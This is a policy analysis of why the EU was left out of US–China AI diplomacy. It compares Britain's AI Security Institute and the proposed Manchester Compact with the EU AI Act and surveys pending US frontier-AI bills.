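**Europe has few leading AI companies.** Csernatoni reports that the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. If this were the main reason for Europe's position, Washington would also leave out other countries without frontier laboratories, whatever their laws, and would court Europe where it has something scarce. Both happened. Japan and Canada had no seat at the US–China talks either, and the Americans invited the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, to the launch of Pax Silica.

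The EU's lack of frontier AI companies explains very well why it was not a party to the talks, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody used the EU as a broker. A go-between does not normally own what the parties are arguing about. Algeria had no hostages in Tehran when it mediated between the United States and Iran, and Switzerland trains no frontier models. The lack of companies is still relevant to brokering, because people who build advanced models also learn how to test them.

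**Washington may prefer to deal with Beijing directly.** If so, it would leave out friendly countries as readily as unfriendly ones, under presidents of either party. Consistent with this, Biden's officials also met their Chinese counterparts without a mediator in 2024, before the present fight over EU law. In *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, which the German Marshall Fund published just before Xi's visit in September 2026, Dylan Welch urged the two governments to start building channels they would need later, even though their recent engagement had produced little besides frustration.

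That frustration matters for Europe because a preference for direct talks can change if the talks fail. The preference also doesn't explain anything about the other seven cases, such as why Washington gave its allies no notice of the Anthropic ban.

**Washington may distrust multilateral rules from anyone.** If so, we would expect it to resist the UN, the G20 and Britain much as it resists Brussels. The Carolina Principles, which Washington put to the whole G20 in September 2026, fit this explanation. According to Stan, Canada had already signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety, so the American request would have been awkward for Canada even if the EU had no AI Act.

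Washington does sign joint texts that it has led. One is the San Francisco Declaration, which *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, treats as an obstacle to cooperation. The American objection is therefore mainly to rules that others could use to constrain the United States. This explains what happened at the summits better than hostility to EU law does, but it does little to explain American objections to the DMA or French taxes, which are not multilateral rules.

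**The EU is divided and depends on America for defence.** If this explains Europe's position, there should be late decisions, competing European positions and a reluctance to retaliate. There is plenty of evidence of all three. For example, the mandate for the San Francisco talks came late, France was absent from the September appeal, and the EU has not used its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

All this made Europe a weaker negotiator, but it does not show that a united EU would have been invited. Britain, which has a single government that can decide quickly, had no seat either. Dependence on American defence also did not stop the Commission from fining X and Google.

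Europe would probably have been absent from the US–China talks even without the DSA or the DMA, because it lacks frontier AI companies and the United States prefers direct talks. American hostility to EU law explains the tariff threats and the visa bans. It may also have made private conversations more guarded, though that would be hard to detect from outside.

### Britain, which has no AI Act

Britain is a useful comparison because its digital laws resemble the EU's except on AI. The Online Safety Act of 2023 makes platforms deal with illegal content and protect children, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, a higher maximum than the DSA's. Britain also has a competition law for large digital companies. Its digital services tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies only to companies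 with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users (Kirkwood, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, 2026).

Britain is not bound by the AI Act, yet it has not had a much easier time than the EU on trade, which suggests that the Act is not the main source of Europe's trouble. *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), written for a campaign group that wants to keep Britain's digital services tax, reports that Trump threatened in April 2026 to "impose a big tariff on the UK" over it. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that the administration later described its threat of 100 per cent tariffs as "not a bluff", and that Britain signalled in August that it might reconsider the tax. Kirkwood cites a report that London would replace the tax only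 once a global solution was in place. Two of the five people whom Rubio barred over online speech were also British.

Britain also provides some of the best evidence that a quarrel over digital law can damage cooperation on AI. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering joint AI research, exports of AI models and data centres, and shared work on AI standards. It also promised closer ties between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it.

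Kirkwood writes that the deal fell through almost immediately because of disagreements over food rules, online safety and digital taxes. Talks restarted in February 2026, but online safety and the tax remained unresolved in October, and by then companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges. So Washington did let a dispute about taxes and platforms hold up an agreement on AI. Having no AI Act did not protect Britain, because the Americans were objecting to other laws.

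#### AISI and its American counterparts

The British and American testing institutes had a closer relationship than the trade negotiators. In 2024 the two institutes signed a partnership and jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American institute and the EU's AI Office do not seem to have published a comparable test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute, AISI, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release.

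AISI's weakness, they point out, is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on goodwill. That may be part of its appeal to laboratories, which can let AISI look for faults without worrying that it will fine them. But because their cooperation is voluntary, a request from the White House can end the arrangement.

In September 2026, as Andy Burnham prepared for his first meeting with Trump as prime minister, he said that AISI's expertise and Britain's ties to the EU, the United States and China could make the country an "honest broker" on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That same week, it emerged that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI could test them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the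 second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration dropped its request within about three weeks. The Straits Times took that as a sign that the American attitude to international work on AI safety had softened, which may be right. Even so, the British government had seen how easily Washington could remove the expertise on which Britain based its claim to be a broker.

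#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and asked governments to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
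- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These aims are broad, and the AI Act and its Code of Practice already cover incident reports and outside evaluation. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

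Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting avoids a quarrel with Washington for now, but it means Britain is asking other countries to accept guardrails that it has not yet put into law.

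The proposal conflicts with the American request that the G20 build nothing new. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside Burnham's government and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. The British aim of starting with technical standards is sensible, since Washington has accepted some of those in the testing network. It would be much harder to persuade Washington to accept a new inspection body.

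The compact will be a fair test of whether Washington objects to rules because Europe wrote them. Its guardrails overlap with the AI Act, but they come from an ally outside the EU and carry no fines. If the Americans reject even a voluntary version, they probably object to common rules of any kind. If they accept it, Brussels will have reason to think that its fines or its reputation were the obstacle. Burnham's chairmanship of the G20 could also contribute to a British success, which would make the result harder to interpret.

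#### What lighter rules bought

Britain has had a larger role than the EU in testing American models. Much of that is because it started early. It created its institute in November 2023, before the AI Act was law, and hired good technical staff. The lack of fines may have helped too.

Light AI regulation gained Britain very little outside its dealings with AI laboratories. Britain got no exemption from the Anthropic ban, no seat at the US–China talks and no relief from pressure over its digital tax. Even in testing, its laws alone cannot explain its advantage, because it also has close intelligence ties with the United States and hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters. Repealing the AI Act would not by itself give the EU a record like AISI's.

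China might find Britain no more neutral than the EU, since Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica and also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Burnham can point out that China attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but Britain had not then joined an American pact on AI supply chains.

### Does regulation give Europe leverage?

Csernatoni argues that regulation is a source of power. She describes Europe's rules as partly "a geopolitical strategy", which works because companies want to sell in a large, rich market. Companies that adapt to EU rules often find it simpler to follow them elsewhere too, which scholars call the Brussels effect. She therefore expects deregulation to reduce Europe's bargaining power.

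A rough calculation shows why companies usually stay. Suppose that a laboratory has revenue of €50 billion a year, earns a fifth of it in the EU and receives the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent:

Maximum fine: €50 billion × 0.03 = €1.5 billion

Yearly revenue in the EU: €50 billion × 0.20 = €10 billion

The laboratory would give up far more revenue by leaving than it would pay in one fine, and complying would probably cost less than either. Changes in the market may strengthen Europe's position. García Herrero reports that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, fell from about 70 per cent in the autumn of 2025 to about 30 per cent a year later. American laboratories still dominate the expensive end of the market, so they have good reason to keep customers who can afford their models.

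The EU's power over American AI companies does not extend to the US government. OpenAI has to answer the AI Office's questions, but a company that dislikes them can complain to Washington, which can threaten a tariff on European wine or, as it did in June, forbid the export of a model.

García Herrero goes further, writing that "rules without leverage are not governance" and doubting that a region can keep out risky digital products when it cannot make alternatives. The same OpenRouter figures support her. Much of the new competition is Chinese, and when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, Europeans can run copies without dealing further with the developer. Threatening such a developer with the loss of European sales may achieve little.

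Csernatoni has a good reply, since she wants heavy investment in European computing and AI companies as well as regulation, which would supply some of what García Herrero finds missing. In the meantime, the AI Office can at least use its power over companies to get information from them. A European official who has read a laboratory's incident reports has something to tell Washington and Beijing, if confidentiality law allows it. This leverage is modest, but the experience of Britain's AISI, which had to wait for permission, suggests that it is worth having.

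American officials such as JD Vance and Andrew Puzder, the ambassador to the EU, argue the opposite, that regulation keeps Europe out of AI diplomacy. On this view, a government that treats American companies as suspects cannot expect American officials to confide in it.

This explanation is partly right, since a company that fears a fine will tell the AI Office less. Europe's reputation for stringent rules may also do harm beyond the text of the law. Csernatoni concedes that this reputation deters investors "whether justified or not", and an American official angry about a fine on Google may not check which EU law it came from.

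But Vance and Puzder were also bargaining for American companies, and their own government's conduct undermines their case. Washington admitted the EU to Pax Silica with all the EU's digital laws in force, and it kept out Britain's testers for a time although Britain had no AI Act. It also no longer treats checks before release as a European oddity. The German Marshall Fund describes a "strident" American review of new models that is voluntary mainly in name. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. That demand makes it hard for the administration to object in principle to a European code that asks for outside evaluators.

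If Brussels softened the AI Act in order to be heard, it would give up the law that Washington has punished least and keep the laws Washington objects to most.

### How long the hostility may last

Three serious bills on frontier AI are now before Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. In some respects the bills would go further than the AI Act.

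| | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
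| EU AI Act | Already law | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. The EU withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025, so Congress is considering a stricter liability rule than the EU was willing to pass.

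None of the bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, until July 2028. Trump, who says he wants to leave AI regulation as it is, could veto any of the bills.

Republican support for AI rules exists but is limited. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July. It would have required audits and incident reporting from the largest developers and replaced a patchwork of state laws with uniform national standards. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally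 joined it. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed for a vote on their own bill in the Senate.

An American law requiring AI testing would give the AI Office a counterpart with similar powers and make it harder for American officials to portray mandatory testing as a European attack on innovation. But it might not make those officials more willing to share, because once the American government had its own evaluators inside OpenAI, it could argue that foreign governments did not need to test the same models and should accept American results.

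The midterm elections will change the fight over speech sooner. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee have called the committee's work on the DSA misleading, and they are unlikely to continue its demands for companies' correspondence with Brussels. But the president can refuse a visa, keep the steel tariffs or open a Section 301 investigation without Congress, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

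Hostility to the DSA could also outlast him. House Republicans have worked hard to argue that the law is censorship, and losing their majority will not change their minds. Vance, who made the same argument in Munich, and Rubio, who imposed the visa bans, could both run for president in 2028.

A Democratic president would probably drop the campaign against the DSA but might keep some of the trade complaints. In 2021 Joe Biden's trade representative announced tariffs on six countries, including Britain, Italy and Spain, over their digital services taxes, but suspended the tariffs at once to allow time for tax talks. If the EU adopts the digital levy its leaders discussed in November, an administration of either party would probably object.

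Opposition to testing frontier models looks the least likely to last. Hashim and colleagues report that Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, now argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. But he can favour such safeguards without wanting Brussels to enforce them, and the AI Office would still have to persuade American officials that a European test adds something to their own.
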